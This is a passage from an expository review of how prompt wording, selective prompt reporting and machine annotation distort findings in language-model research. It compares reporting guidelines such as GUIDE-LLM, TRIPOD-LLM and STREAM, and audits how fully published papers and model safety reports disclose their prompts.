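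Dropping a faulty prompt after seeing the results can still be right. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested five wordings on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. One wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it were cut off at the length limit. Messing excluded it and reported that prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score without it, but would have accounted for 70% with it if the truncated replies were marked wrong. Readers who disagree with the exclusion can use the second figure.

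### Ten prompts and a 5% error rate

Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance that a statistical test will find an effect when there is none. If a researcher tries ten prompts and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten tests avoid a false finding is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance of at least one false finding is therefore

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

In practice the errors are not independent, because the same model answers questions about the same items. If the acts against strangers happen to be milder than those against friends, most wordings will show the same spurious gap. This correlation lowers the chance of at least one false positive below 40%. If all ten prompts always gave the same result, they would amount to a single test, and the chance would be 5%. The table gives values in between for a researcher looking for an effect in one direction. It assumes that the test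 statistics are normally distributed and that every pair of prompts is equally correlated.

| Correlation between prompts | Chance of at least one false finding in ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 12% |
| 1 | 5% |

Results from closely related prompts are correlated, so finding an effect with nine of ten such wordings is much weaker evidence than nine independent confirmations.

Selection inflates scores as well as significance. Messing gives the expected inflation from reporting the best of K attempts as

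E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] · σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the score and each Z is a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For ten attempts the first factor is about 1.5, so if σ is 2 points, the best of ten will be about 3 points too high on average.

### Conclusions drawn from machine annotations

The 5% rate applies when the data are sound. When a model labels the texts, its mistakes can produce false findings at a much higher rate, even for a researcher who tries only one prompt. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured this on 37 annotation tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task at temperature zero, and collected 13 million labels.

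They then tested 2,361 hypotheses that a researcher might have, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and one on the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted an error whenever the model's labels and the human labels led to different conclusions about whether there was a significant effect, or about its direction.

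| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Found an effect that the human labels did not show | 26% | 26% |
| Missed an effect that the human labels showed | 32% | 59% |
| Found a significant effect in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three rows, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without an effect. By the same measure, conclusions drawn at random would be wrong 62.5% of the time. The 31% includes cases where the human labels give a p-value just under 0.05 and the model's labels give one just over it. Errors were most common near that threshold, but Baumann and colleagues also found many far from it.

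The rates in the table apply to researchers who choose a configuration in good faith. Someone searching for a false result would usually find one. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect, and in 68.3% of the cases with a real effect, at least one combination reversed it. Even a search limited to the seven best models could produce a false effect for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no effect. Those models had at least 35 combinations per task, with an average false-positive rate of about 27%. If their errors were independent, at least one combination would have produced a false effect for almost every such hypothesis, so the combinations must tend to fail on the same hypotheses.

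Baumann and colleagues write that a "handful of prompt paraphrases" is enough to make almost anything significant, but their search also varied the model, so these figures do not isolate the effect of wording. In a regression predicting errors, the choice between prompts with and without few-shot examples accounted for 0.1% of the explained variance, and that between brief and detailed prompts for 0.01%. These small shares mean that neither style was reliably safer, but changing the prompt could still change conclusions, since gains and losses can cancel here too.

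The best models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones can fail in the same way. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, used ten configurations of generative models, including GPT-5.5, to label tweets by American legislators as civil or uncivil, then estimated the difference between the parties. All ten configurations put the difference in the opposite direction from the human coding, and eight of the results were statistically significant. A researcher who tried and reported all ten would still have reached the wrong conclusion, so full disclosure of prompts can't replace a check against human labels. In the tests by Baumann and colleagues, 100 human labels, used on their own, kept false positives to around 10%.

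### Logs, preregistration and held-out data

The simplest protection is a log of every prompt the researcher tried, with the reason for dropping any that were not reported. Readers can then correct for the number of attempts. If the researcher tried ten prompts, readers can require significance at 0.5% instead of 5%, which keeps the overall chance of a false finding at or below 5% however the results are correlated. This method, the Bonferroni correction, is stricter than necessary when the correlation is high.

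Baumann and colleagues recommend documenting every combination of model and prompt. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's disclosure list requires the full text of the final prompt but only a summary of the variants tested, which is not enough to rerun them. Either way, outsiders must rely on the researcher's honesty, because they cannot tell whether the record is complete.

Preregistration reduces this reliance. The researcher deposits the prompts, items and planned analysis in a public registry before collecting any data. This works in an experiment on people because the data do not exist yet. But a language model is always available, so a researcher can run the whole study privately, find a prompt that gives the desired result, and then register it.

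Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way round this. The researcher registers the study and the rules for which future models qualify, then runs the study on the first qualifying model to come out. Among the models they followed, the wait would have averaged about two weeks.

To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues ran eleven configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models, in two tasks where they knew there was nothing to find. One was to spot AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020. The other was to say which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day was lower about half the time. A configuration counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. Hacks that succeeded on one model failed on the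 next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In a preregistered trial, they failed in six of seven cases.

The diary result is less impressive than it looks. With 100 pairs of days, a model guessing at random would reach 53% in about 31% of attempts, so a configuration that got there by luck would fall short the next time in about 69% of cases, close to the 73% observed. Only two of the 44 hacks reached the 59% needed for a significant result. Stopping lucky results is still useful, but this experiment provides little evidence about whether a prompt that strongly pushes one model towards an answer would do the same to its successor.

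Waiting for the next model also doesn't help someone studying a particular model's moral views, because the successor may have different ones. That researcher can instead develop the prompt on fifty of the two hundred acts, chosen at random, and then run the final version once on the other 150. A wording that did well only because of some quirk in the fifty acts would have no advantage on the rest.

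Testing a prompt on held-out items removes the effect of luck, but not bias from the wording. A prompt that began "Surely it is worse to hurt a friend" might well produce a gap between friends and strangers on any set of acts. Readers would need to see the prompt, and preferably the results under other wordings, to recognise that the question produced the gap. For the same reason, the researcher should choose the prompt by a criterion other than the size of the gap, such as how many replies are readable or how often the model gives the same answer when asked again.

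### Reporting several prompts together

In a multi-prompt evaluation, researchers test a claim with several wordings and report the distribution of results instead of choosing a single winner. Mizrahi and colleagues called for this after finding that paraphrasing prompts could change how models ranked. But researchers could also pick a convenient set of wordings, so they need to fix the set before they see the main results.

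Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives advice for studies in which models rate texts. The researcher first settles the criteria and then varies only features that should not matter, such as the order of the descriptions or the role assigned to the model. Two experts check that the versions are equivalent. Kishore suggests six to ten paraphrases and warns that versions that change the criteria exaggerate the effect of wording, while nearly identical versions hide it.

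Kishore would also vary the output format, but Messing would keep it fixed, along with the task, the inserted material, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. Messing's rule seems safer, given how much one missing instruction about letters changed the MMLU results. By either standard, "Should I pull the lever?" and "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" are different questions and belong in separate sets, because an average over both would not describe the answer to either one.

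Many researchers have a model write the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest this may make a test too easy, because a model tends to standardise language and other models may prefer model-written text. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compared model-written and human-written prompts for their own tasks and found largely similar scores, so the concern may not apply everywhere.

Which model looks better can depend on how the results are summarised. In this invented example, two models answer the same questions under five prompts, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

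| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 90 |
| 2 | 81 | 88 |
| 3 | 80 | 84 |
| 4 | 79 | 76 |
| 5 | 78 | 67 |
| Mean | 80 | 81 |
| Range | 4 | 23 |
| Worst | 78 | 67 |

A paper that used only prompt 1 would report B ahead by 8 points, and one that used only prompt 5 would report A ahead by 11. B's mean over the five prompts is one point higher, but the difference between A and B varies so much from prompt to prompt that this is no evidence that B is better in general.

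The mean score across prompts is the right summary when the question is how a model does under a typical reasonable prompt. The range should accompany it, along with the number of prompts tried, because the range depends on that number. The worst score matters when a single failure would be serious, as with a claim that a model never gives dangerous medical advice, though an untried prompt could do worse. The best score is fair evidence that a model can do something at all, provided the researcher confirms the result on new items.

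Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that changing the prompts can change how models rank. They tested six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can find texts with similar meanings, using about 40 prompts for each of eleven tasks. For most of the models, the published scores tended to lie above the median across prompts, although some were unusually low. Any of the six models could come first if it had its best prompts and the other five had their worst. That scenario is extreme, since one person would have to control every model's prompts, but giving only bge-large its best prompts and leaving the others with their defaults still moved it from fifth place to third.

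### A standard script

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose limiting researchers' freedom in writing prompts by giving them a standard script for classifying texts, with blanks to fill in. The script begins with an optional role for the model, followed by the task and a definition of each category, with signs that a text does or does not belong in it. Rules for borderline cases, the output format and any few-shot examples follow in a fixed order. If two research groups use the script and get different results, they can at least rule out differences in layout. The script also makes it easy to see which parts a later study could vary.

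The objection is that a shared script makes results comparable without making them general. Suppose the script's layout leads models to overuse the category that comes first. Every study that lists "uncivil" first would then overcount incivility, and their agreement would look like successful replication. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera themselves treat the prompt as fixed when asking whether a result can be replicated, and as something to vary when asking whether it is robust. A shared script therefore helps with replication, but researchers have to depart from it to test robustness.

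The researcher also has to write the script's definitions and signs, so someone determined to get a particular result could tune those instead. The script does not suit studies of a model's own moral judgement, because a researcher who lists signs that an act is wrong is telling the model how to judge. For annotation, a reasonable compromise is to include the script among the prompts in a multi-prompt evaluation.

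### More wordings or more runs

Many experiments run one prompt about 100 times for each combination of model and question. Testing ten wordings 100 times each would cost ten times as much, but a researcher can also divide the original 100 runs among the ten. With K prompts and R runs of each, the standard error of the average, a measure of its likely distance from the true value, is

SE = √( B²/K + W²/(KR) )

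B is the standard deviation of the true rates under different wordings, and W is the standard deviation of single answers around the rate for their wording. If a model would answer yes 50% of the time on average over all reasonable wordings, and B is 10 percentage points, then W is about 49 points.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 100 runs | 100 | 11.1 |
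| 1 prompt, 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 10.1 |
| 10 prompts, 10 runs each | 100 | 5.8 |
| 100 prompts, 1 run each | 100 | 5.0 |
| 10 prompts, 100 runs each | 1,000 | 3.5 |

Running a single prompt ten times as often hardly reduces the error, while spreading the original 100 runs over ten prompts nearly halves it. The usual calculation for 1,000 runs of one prompt ignores variation from wording, so its standard error of 1.6 points makes the result look far more precise than it is. Messing found this effect in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of model answers. With one judge model, one prompt and 2,000 comparisons, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because more data had narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to that average.

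By this formula the best design is 100 prompts with one run each, and *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a related problem. The derivation assumes that extra prompts take no work, but someone has to write each paraphrase and check that it is equivalent. In the example, going from 10 prompts to 100 would reduce the error by less than a point, which hardly justifies writing 90 more paraphrases.

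Researchers still need repeated runs to find out what a particular wording does. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns against judging a prompt by a single response. The standard error of the yes rate for one wording is still about 16 percentage points with ten runs, and falls to 5 with a hundred. Himmelreich wanted to compare wordings, so running each one 100 times was sensible. A researcher who wants to know how often GPT-4o would divert the trolley across reasonable wordings would do better with more wordings and fewer runs of each.

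The benefit also depends on B, which can be small. Prompt wording made little difference to Messing's MMLU scores once the faulty prompt was removed. In a safety test where models judged other models' replies, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance and the choice of judge for 44%, so adding judges was much more useful than adding prompts. Messing recommends running a small pilot to find where the variation lies before spending the rest of the budget. For moral dilemmas like the trolley problem, the pilot would probably show that it's better to add wordings.

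## What reporting guidelines require and what published studies do

Until recently, researchers had no agreed standard for reporting prompts, so authors decided for themselves whether to print the exact text or mention the versions they had rejected. Since 2025, several groups have written guidelines that list what a paper should disclose. Four of them cover prompts in some detail:

- *GUIDE-LLM*, for behavioural and social science, has 14 core items and eight optional ones. Feuerriegel and colleagues published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in June 2026.
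- TRIPOD-LLM, for health research, extends an older checklist for medical prediction models. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, set out its 19 main items.
- Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, separate what authors "must" report from what they "should". Their latest version dates from May 2026.
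- Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, use "must", "should" and "may", and based their ranking on a survey of reviewers.

None of this binds an author until a journal or conference adopts the guideline. The table compares what the four ask for on prompts.

| What the paper discloses | *GUIDE-LLM* | TRIPOD-LLM | Baltes and colleagues | Korn and colleagues |
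|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text of the prompts | Core | No item | Must | Must |
| System message | Core | No item | Not listed separately | Not listed separately |
| Few-shot examples | Core, as part of the exact prompt | No item | Should | Must name the technique |
| How the researchers developed the prompt | Core, in a note to the item on exact prompts | Listed | Should | Should |
| Reasons for the design | Optional | Not listed separately | Should | Must |
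| Comparison with other wordings | Optional | No item | Should, if tested | Should |
| Full record of prompts and replies | Optional | No item | Should | No item |

The checklists for behavioural science and for health research have nearly opposite priorities. GUIDE-LLM requires the text of the prompt and makes the reasons behind it optional. TRIPOD-LLM requires "the processes used during prompt design, curation, and selection" and the data used to develop the prompts, but no item explicitly requires the prompts themselves, so a health study could complete the checklist and give readers only a summary of them. Another item requires researchers to state whether their code is available, and code often contains the prompts, but a statement that it is unavailable would satisfy that item. TRIPOD-LLM does cover how researchers selected the prompt, which readers cannot learn from its text alone.

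*GUIDE-LLM* also makes a generous exception for authors who cannot share full prompts because of privacy or length. They may give a redacted or representative example, or a link to a repository. Privacy can be a good reason to withhold a full prompt, but length is a poor one because a repository can hold long prompts.

Baltes and colleagues are stricter: they want the complete set of prompts in public supplementary material and accept only privacy, anonymity or confidentiality as grounds for withholding any of it. Authors must also state which prompts went to which version of which model. But they say only that authors "should" report exact formatting, such as whether spaces were preserved and how computer code was marked off. This is odd, because their introduction cites the large effects of formatting that Sclar and colleagues found. The weaker wording matters little if authors publish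 the files their scripts used, which preserve the formatting, but it matters more when someone retypes a prompt for a paper.

Prompts are harder to report in full when the model runs as an agent. A coding agent, which carries out programming tasks in many steps, may automatically receive a file of project instructions and descriptions of the tools it can use, all of which are part of the prompt. Baltes and colleagues require authors to say which of these files and tools they used, but only recommend publishing the full contents. Feuerriegel and colleagues accept that reporting verbatim prompts may be impractical for agents and suggest sharing source code or configuration files instead. With the code and the files, another researcher could probably regenerate most of the prompt, but not what the tools returned during a particular run.

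### How experts chose the items in GUIDE-LLM

Feuerriegel and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts fill in a questionnaire independently, the organisers revise it based on their answers, and the experts respond again. The organisers registered their plan, including the rule for accepting items, in September 2025.

A core team of ten drafted 29 candidate items. In the first round, 68 experts rated each item from −2 ("strongly exclude") to +2 ("strongly include"). The team dropped an item on environmental impact, whose average rating was negative, and merged several others, leaving 22. In the second round, 80 experts voted to include or exclude each item. Fourteen items received the required majority of more than two thirds, and the other eight became optional.

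| Item | Average rating, round 1 | Votes to include, round 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and exact version | 1.8 | 100% | Core |
| Exact prompts | 1.7 | 98.8% | Core |
| System-wide instructions | 1.2 | 87.5% | Core |
| Code that sent the prompts | 1.3 | 85.0% | Core |
| Conversation transcripts | 0.6 | 66.2% | Optional |
| Rationale for the prompt design | 0.4 | 36.2% | Optional |

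The vote on transcripts fell one short, with 53 in favour and 54 needed. The vote on the rationale failed clearly, which is defensible because another team can rerun a prompt without knowing why the original team chose the wording. A note to the checklist item on exact prompts asks authors to document any refinements to a prompt and say whether they made them after seeing interim results. An author in a hurry could paste in the final prompt, skip the note and consider the item complete.

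Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The experts were also co-authors of the article, which gave them a reason to take part. The core team wrote all the candidate items. Twelve of the 80 experts joined only for the second round, a departure from the registered plan. The organisers had recruited them to broaden the panel geographically, but 68 of the 80 still came from North America or Europe. The second round had no option to abstain, so experts had to vote even on items outside their expertise.

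These weaknesses could hardly explain a vote of 79 to 1 for exact prompts, but they could easily have decided the vote on transcripts. Some items that did well in the first round failed in the second. Several experts said informally that they still valued those items but wanted the core list to suit almost any study, though the organisers did not collect reasons systematically. The votes show what experienced researchers consider good practice, but they are not evidence that studies which follow the checklist are easier to replicate.

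### What software-engineering papers disclose

Korn and colleagues compared their guideline with what published papers do. From 2,090 papers published since 2022 at three leading software-engineering conferences, they selected 286 that used generative models to automate software-engineering tasks. They then asked 612 people who had reviewed for those conferences how important each kind of disclosure was, and analysed 89 of the replies.

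| Disclosure | Papers: yes | Papers: yes or partly | Reviewers who call it essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | 92% | – | 98% |
| Exact version of the model | 16% | – | 82% |
| Exact prompts | 58% | 70% | 69% |
| Description of the prompts | 66% | 75% | 88% |
| Reasons for the wording or structure | 51% | 59% | 55% |
| Prompts as a threat to validity | 22% | 23% | 61% |

The article gives both figures for exact prompts, one in the text and one in a table, without explaining the difference. The higher one almost certainly includes papers coded "partially", because the article labels the higher figure for descriptions that way. This code applies to papers that used several prompts or models and did not treat them all the same way. All prompts were given word for word in 165 papers, some in 34 and none in 87.

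A paper could get a "yes" in this audit for templates with placeholders, even without the material that filled them. The share of papers from which a reader could rebuild every prompt is therefore probably below 58%. The figure could also be too low, because the question was whether the paper itself provided the prompts, and papers with prompts only in an online repository may have counted as a "no".

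Korn and colleagues had three models help select the papers for their article. They print the instructions from their own filtering prompt but replace its four few-shot examples with a description in braces. Their guideline lets authors shorten a prompt with a template in this way. Readers who want the examples have to look for them in the online replication package.

Only 47 of the 286 papers gave a date or snapshot for the model, so by this count at most one paper in six identified both the exact prompt and the exact model. The count is strict, because it treats "llama3 70b" as a name without a version, although the name and size of a downloadable model come much closer to identifying a fixed set of weights than "GPT-4" does. But the most common entries were "gpt-3.5-turbo" and "gpt-4", for which the missing date does matter.

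Of the 89 reviewers in the survey, 78 called a description of the prompts essential, and 61 said the same of the exact text. Some of them would therefore accept a paper that describes its prompts well but doesn't include them. The survey probably overstates the demand for exact prompts, because only 15% of those contacted gave complete answers, and people who care about prompts were more likely to reply.

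Korn and colleagues assigned "must", "should" and "may" by comparing the typical ratings of different items rather than requiring a fixed majority. Giving reasons for the wording became a "must" when 55% of reviewers called it essential. Under the two-thirds threshold that Feuerriegel and colleagues used, three of the seven "must" items would have failed: giving reasons for the wording, naming the prompting techniques, and discussing prompts as a threat to validity. Reporting exact prompts would have passed by two votes. The two guidelines therefore disagree about giving reasons partly because their voting rules differ, though reviewers in software engineering do seem to favour it more than the behavioural-science panel did.

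### What medical studies disclose

In *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, Jeong, Cha and Suh (2026) searched eight databases for studies of chatbots that could hold a conversation with cancer patients or their caregivers. Of the eight studies they found, five reported their prompts only partially and three did not report them at all.

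"Complete" here meant that a study described the system message, the user message and the model's settings. None of the five partial studies was missing only settings such as the temperature. One reported its system message, two reported a user message, and two reported only settings, so at most three of the eight studies disclosed any part of a prompt. Seven of the eight did not report a system message, which is where developers can tell such a chatbot how to respond to someone who is frightened or in pain.

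Eight studies are too few to support a percentage for medicine as a whole, but a larger review had similar findings. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* scored 23 studies of kidney medicine against TRIPOD-LLM and found that details of the models and prompting were often missing.

### Safety evaluations by AI developers

AI companies run experiments on their own models before release, including tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They publish the results in documents called system cards or model reports. A low score on the weapons tests is reassuring, so a poor prompt could make a dangerous model look harmless.

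STREAM, a reporting standard for such tests, came out in August 2025. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests, of which these bear most directly on prompts:

- an example question and response
- the exact version of the model
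- the safety measures that were active during the test, and how the testers adapted to them
- the techniques used to elicit answers, "in sufficient detail"
- results under alternative testing conditions

This is less than the academic guidelines require, since one example question is not the whole test. The difference exists because some questions about weapons could help an attacker, and because published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without having the skill. For sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The public still cannot repeat the test, but someone outside the company has seen the material. Both reasons for secrecy apply only weakly to the general instructions placed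 around the questions, so a developer could often publish those in full.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None included an example question from the ChemBio tests or full details of how the testers elicited the answers. The most complete account of a single test, in the o3 report, met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part. No account of a test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

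The companies could not have followed STREAM, because it did not exist yet. All three assessors had helped to write the standard, though they sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them. The assessors chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of their time, so other companies were probably disclosing less. Reports on models released since then may be better or worse.

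The Claude report describes a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons only in general terms, so readers cannot tell whether the questions test recall of facts or the ability to plan. The same score would be far more worrying if they test planning.

The other example is a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, where an easier answer format apparently hid an improvement between models. OpenAI asked its models to pick the single correct option, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends asking for every correct option, which is harder. When it tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, although the two versions also contained slightly different questions. OpenAI did state which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later, but a reader of the o3 report had no way to know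 that the format affected the comparison.

STREAM is voluntary, but developers who offer general-purpose models in the European Union also have legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is part of a code that helps them meet those duties. McCaslin and colleagues call tests for dangerous capabilities a key component of the code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies do not have to follow the code and can show compliance with the law in other ways.

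Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the law by requesting information from developers or access to their models, a power that outside researchers lack. Such a request could presumably cover the prompts used in a safety test, even unpublished ones, which would let the Commission check the developer's claims. Other scientists would not see the prompts unless the Commission or the company released them.

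### Why practice lags behind the guidelines

Korn and colleagues suggest several reasons why papers omit what reviewers want. Conferences limit page counts, so authors cut details that seem minor. Many researchers regard prompt wording as an implementation detail rather than part of the method. Reviewers also disagree about what is essential, so authors get inconsistent feedback and give prompts a lower priority next time. These explanations are plausible, but Korn and colleagues did not test them.

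Page limits may explain some missing prompts, since a long template with few-shot examples can fill a page. They cannot explain why exact model versions were among the rarest disclosures in the audit, because a name like "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" takes up less than a line. Korn and colleagues think that some authors do not know that a model can change under the same name, or believe that the changes are negligible. That seems a better explanation, and it suggests that extra space for appendices would help authors report prompts but not versions.

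Disagreement among reviewers cannot fully explain the missing prompts either. Suppose that each paper has three reviewers, drawn at random from a group in which 69% consider exact prompts essential. The chance that none of the three does is 0.31³, or about 3%. At least one reviewer would therefore have grounds to ask for the prompts in about 97% of cases, but 30% of the papers in the audit contained no prompts. The people who answered the survey may care more than most reviewers, or reviewers may not always insist on what they call essential. Opinions may also have changed, because many of these papers were written by mid-2024, before the survey.

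Baltes and colleagues advise reviewers to treat missing prompts in most cases as grounds for minor revision rather than rejection. This is sensible, because authors who have kept their prompts can easily add them. They also suggest that reviewers ask whether a new team could use exactly the same prompts in exactly the same way, which is a clearer standard than whether the description is adequate. But a request for revision only helps if a reviewer makes it and an editor checks the result.

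Another explanation is that authors had no suitable guideline to follow. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, an audit of radiology research, attributes inconsistent reporting to a lack of standards, since older checklists for medical AI did not account for models that can answer the same prompt differently each time. This excuse was reasonable before 2025 but is weaker now.

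### Whether checklists change practice

There is hardly any evidence yet that the new guidelines have changed how researchers report prompts. Korn and colleagues found that papers followed slightly more of their eleven recommendations over the years, with yearly medians between 4.5 and 6. The guidelines cannot explain this increase, because most of these papers were finished before any of the four appeared. Korn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether adopting their guideline improves research.

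In the review of cancer chatbots, only one of the eight studies cited a reporting guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, and it was also the only one to report its system message. The guideline may not explain the better reporting, since researchers who look for one are probably more careful than average. That study also did not report a user message or the model's settings, so following the guideline did not produce a complete record. The low uptake is weak evidence against checklists, because TRIPOD-LLM appeared in January 2025. Two of the eight studies came out in 2024, and work on some of the others may have finished before the guideline was available.

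Critics argue that long checklists burden authors and encourage them to tick boxes without disclosing much. Feuerriegel and colleagues responded to this concern by cutting their list from 29 items to 14. They concede that authors can reduce any checklist to box-ticking, but report that in their experience as supervisors and reviewers, people often leave out even the exact prompt or model version. A short reminder could help a lot if the main cause is forgetfulness or ignorance, but it would help much less with authors who know the prompt is missing and prefer not to publish it.

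McCaslin and colleagues cite clinical trials, which have long had a reporting standard called CONSORT, as a field that has benefited from such rules. This is encouraging, but language model research may not benefit as much, since a guideline's effect probably depends on whether journals enforce it. A direct test would compare papers from before and after a journal made a checklist compulsory with papers from a similar journal that did not. The researchers would need to try rebuilding the prompts from each paper, because authors can complete a checklist without reporting their prompts in full.

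## What a complete prompt record contains

Checklists name the parts of a prompt that authors should disclose, but a filled-in example gives a better idea of the detail involved. Suppose that researchers want to know how harshly a model judges minor wrongs. They write 60 one-sentence stories and have the model rate each one ten times. The model, Example-8B, is invented, but it resembles real ones that researchers can download and run themselves. A paper might describe the procedure in one sentence:

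"We used few-shot prompting to have a language model rate how wrong 60 everyday acts were on a seven-point scale."

The table shows the record for one of the 600 calls and how much of it the sentence preserves. The symbol ⏎ marks a line break.

| Part | Record | What the summary keeps |
|---|---|---|
| System message | "You will read short stories about everyday behaviour." | Nothing |
| Few-shot examples, in this order | (1) "Story: Ana borrowed a ladder and returned it the same day.⏎Rating: 1" (2) "Story: Ben read his sister's diary aloud at a party.⏎Rating: 6" | That there were examples |
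| User template | "How wrong is the behaviour in the last story? Use a number from 1 (not wrong) to 7 (extremely wrong).⏎⏎{example 1}⏎⏎{example 2}⏎⏎Story: {story}⏎Rating:" | The topic and the length of the scale, but not its direction |
| Filled item (story 17) | "Carla promised to drive a friend to the airport but stayed in bed because she was tired." | "Everyday acts" |
| Rendered prompt | (marker that opens the system message) Current date: 12 October 2026.⏎You will read short stories about everyday behaviour. (marker that closes it) (marker that opens the user message) How wrong is the behaviour in the last story? Use a number from 1 (not wrong) to 7 (extremely wrong).⏎⏎Story: Ana borrowed a ladder and returned it the same day.⏎Rating: 1⏎⏎Story: Ben read his sister's diary aloud at a party.⏎Rating: 6⏎⏎Story: Carla promised to drive a friend to the airport but stayed in bed because she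 was tired.⏎Rating: (marker that closes it) (marker that opens the model's reply) | Nothing |
| Settings | Example-8B, release of 2 September 2026, on the researchers' own computer; name and version of the software that ran it; runs on 12–14 October 2026, with the date in the prompt fixed at 12 October; temperature 0.7; limit of 30 tokens; seeds 1 to 10; a separate call for each rating; no tools | "A language model" |
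| Raw answer | "5/7. She broke a promise for a poor reason." | Nothing |
| Parsing rule | Take the first whole number from 1 to 7. If there is none, record the answer as missing and do not ask again. | Nothing |

The record should include the parsing rule, because a script that took the last number in the raw answer would have recorded 7 instead of 5. The rendered prompt contains a date that the researchers did not write, because the model's template adds one.

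### Spaces, order and inserted text

The record separates the stories with a blank line, but a semicolon or a number sign would also work. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, found that this choice could change scores on MMLU by as much as 23% in either direction. By changing the separator, they could put any of the models they compared in first place. Larger models were no less sensitive. Naming the separator in the prompt made the results more stable.

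Word processors and page layouts often alter characters in a prompt, for instance by turning straight quotation marks into curly ones, so a plain text file is the safest form of publication. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints its role markers in full but states that it added line breaks for readability, so a reader cannot tell which line breaks the models received. The paper does report that, for some tasks, the researchers wrote the first characters of the model's reply themselves. The model continued from that text, so it was part of the prompt.

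If a script shuffles the answer options, the log should store the order used in each call, because readers cannot tell from "we randomised the order" which order produced which answer. Researchers can report a random seed instead only if they also publish the shuffling code and its software version, since another version may produce a different order from the same seed.

Earlier turns of a conversation are part of the prompt too. Turner, Appaji and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Extract Metadata for Annotation of Human Neuroimaging Publications*, had ChatGPT read 25 articles and identify which of three types of brain scan each one reported. It made 12 errors in 75 labels, an accuracy of 84%. For the nine articles with wrong answers, the researchers opened a new session, typed "Please summarize this paper", and then repeated the original prompt word for word. This left only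 two errors and raised the accuracy to 97.3%. They do not report rerunning the nine articles without the summary, so some of the gain may come from asking again. But a reader who had only the original prompt would not know that the better score came from a longer conversation.

When a script inserts a document into the prompt, the record should include the exact text inserted as well as a reference to its source. In another of the researchers' tasks, one article gave a scanner setting as 7°, with a raised zero in place of the degree sign. Their software converted this to 70, and the model reported 70. Anyone checking the answer against the published article would have blamed the model. The record should also include any passages that a search system retrieves during a run, because the search may return something else next time.

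When a model can use tools, such as a program that opens files, it receives a description of each one. Baltes and colleagues point out that the wording and order of these descriptions influence which tool the model chooses. The descriptions may also fail to reach the model. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) sent some requests through a gateway, a program that translates between two companies' formats. With its default settings, the gateway dropped all 24 tool descriptions without warning, and all six models failed the compatibility test. The researchers could trace the failure to the gateway because they were logging the requests on both sides of it, whereas a log made only before the gateway would not have shown that the descriptions were missing.

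### Stating that there was no system message

Researchers who send no system message should say so. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether there was no system message or the researchers left it out of the report, and a system message can change the results. *One Battle After Another* (2025), which tests how well models follow instructions over many turns, compared 50 conversations with and without a system message. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro's robustness score fell from 61% to 52%, while Llama 4's rose slightly. The simulated users' styles also varied at random, so the small rise may be noise.

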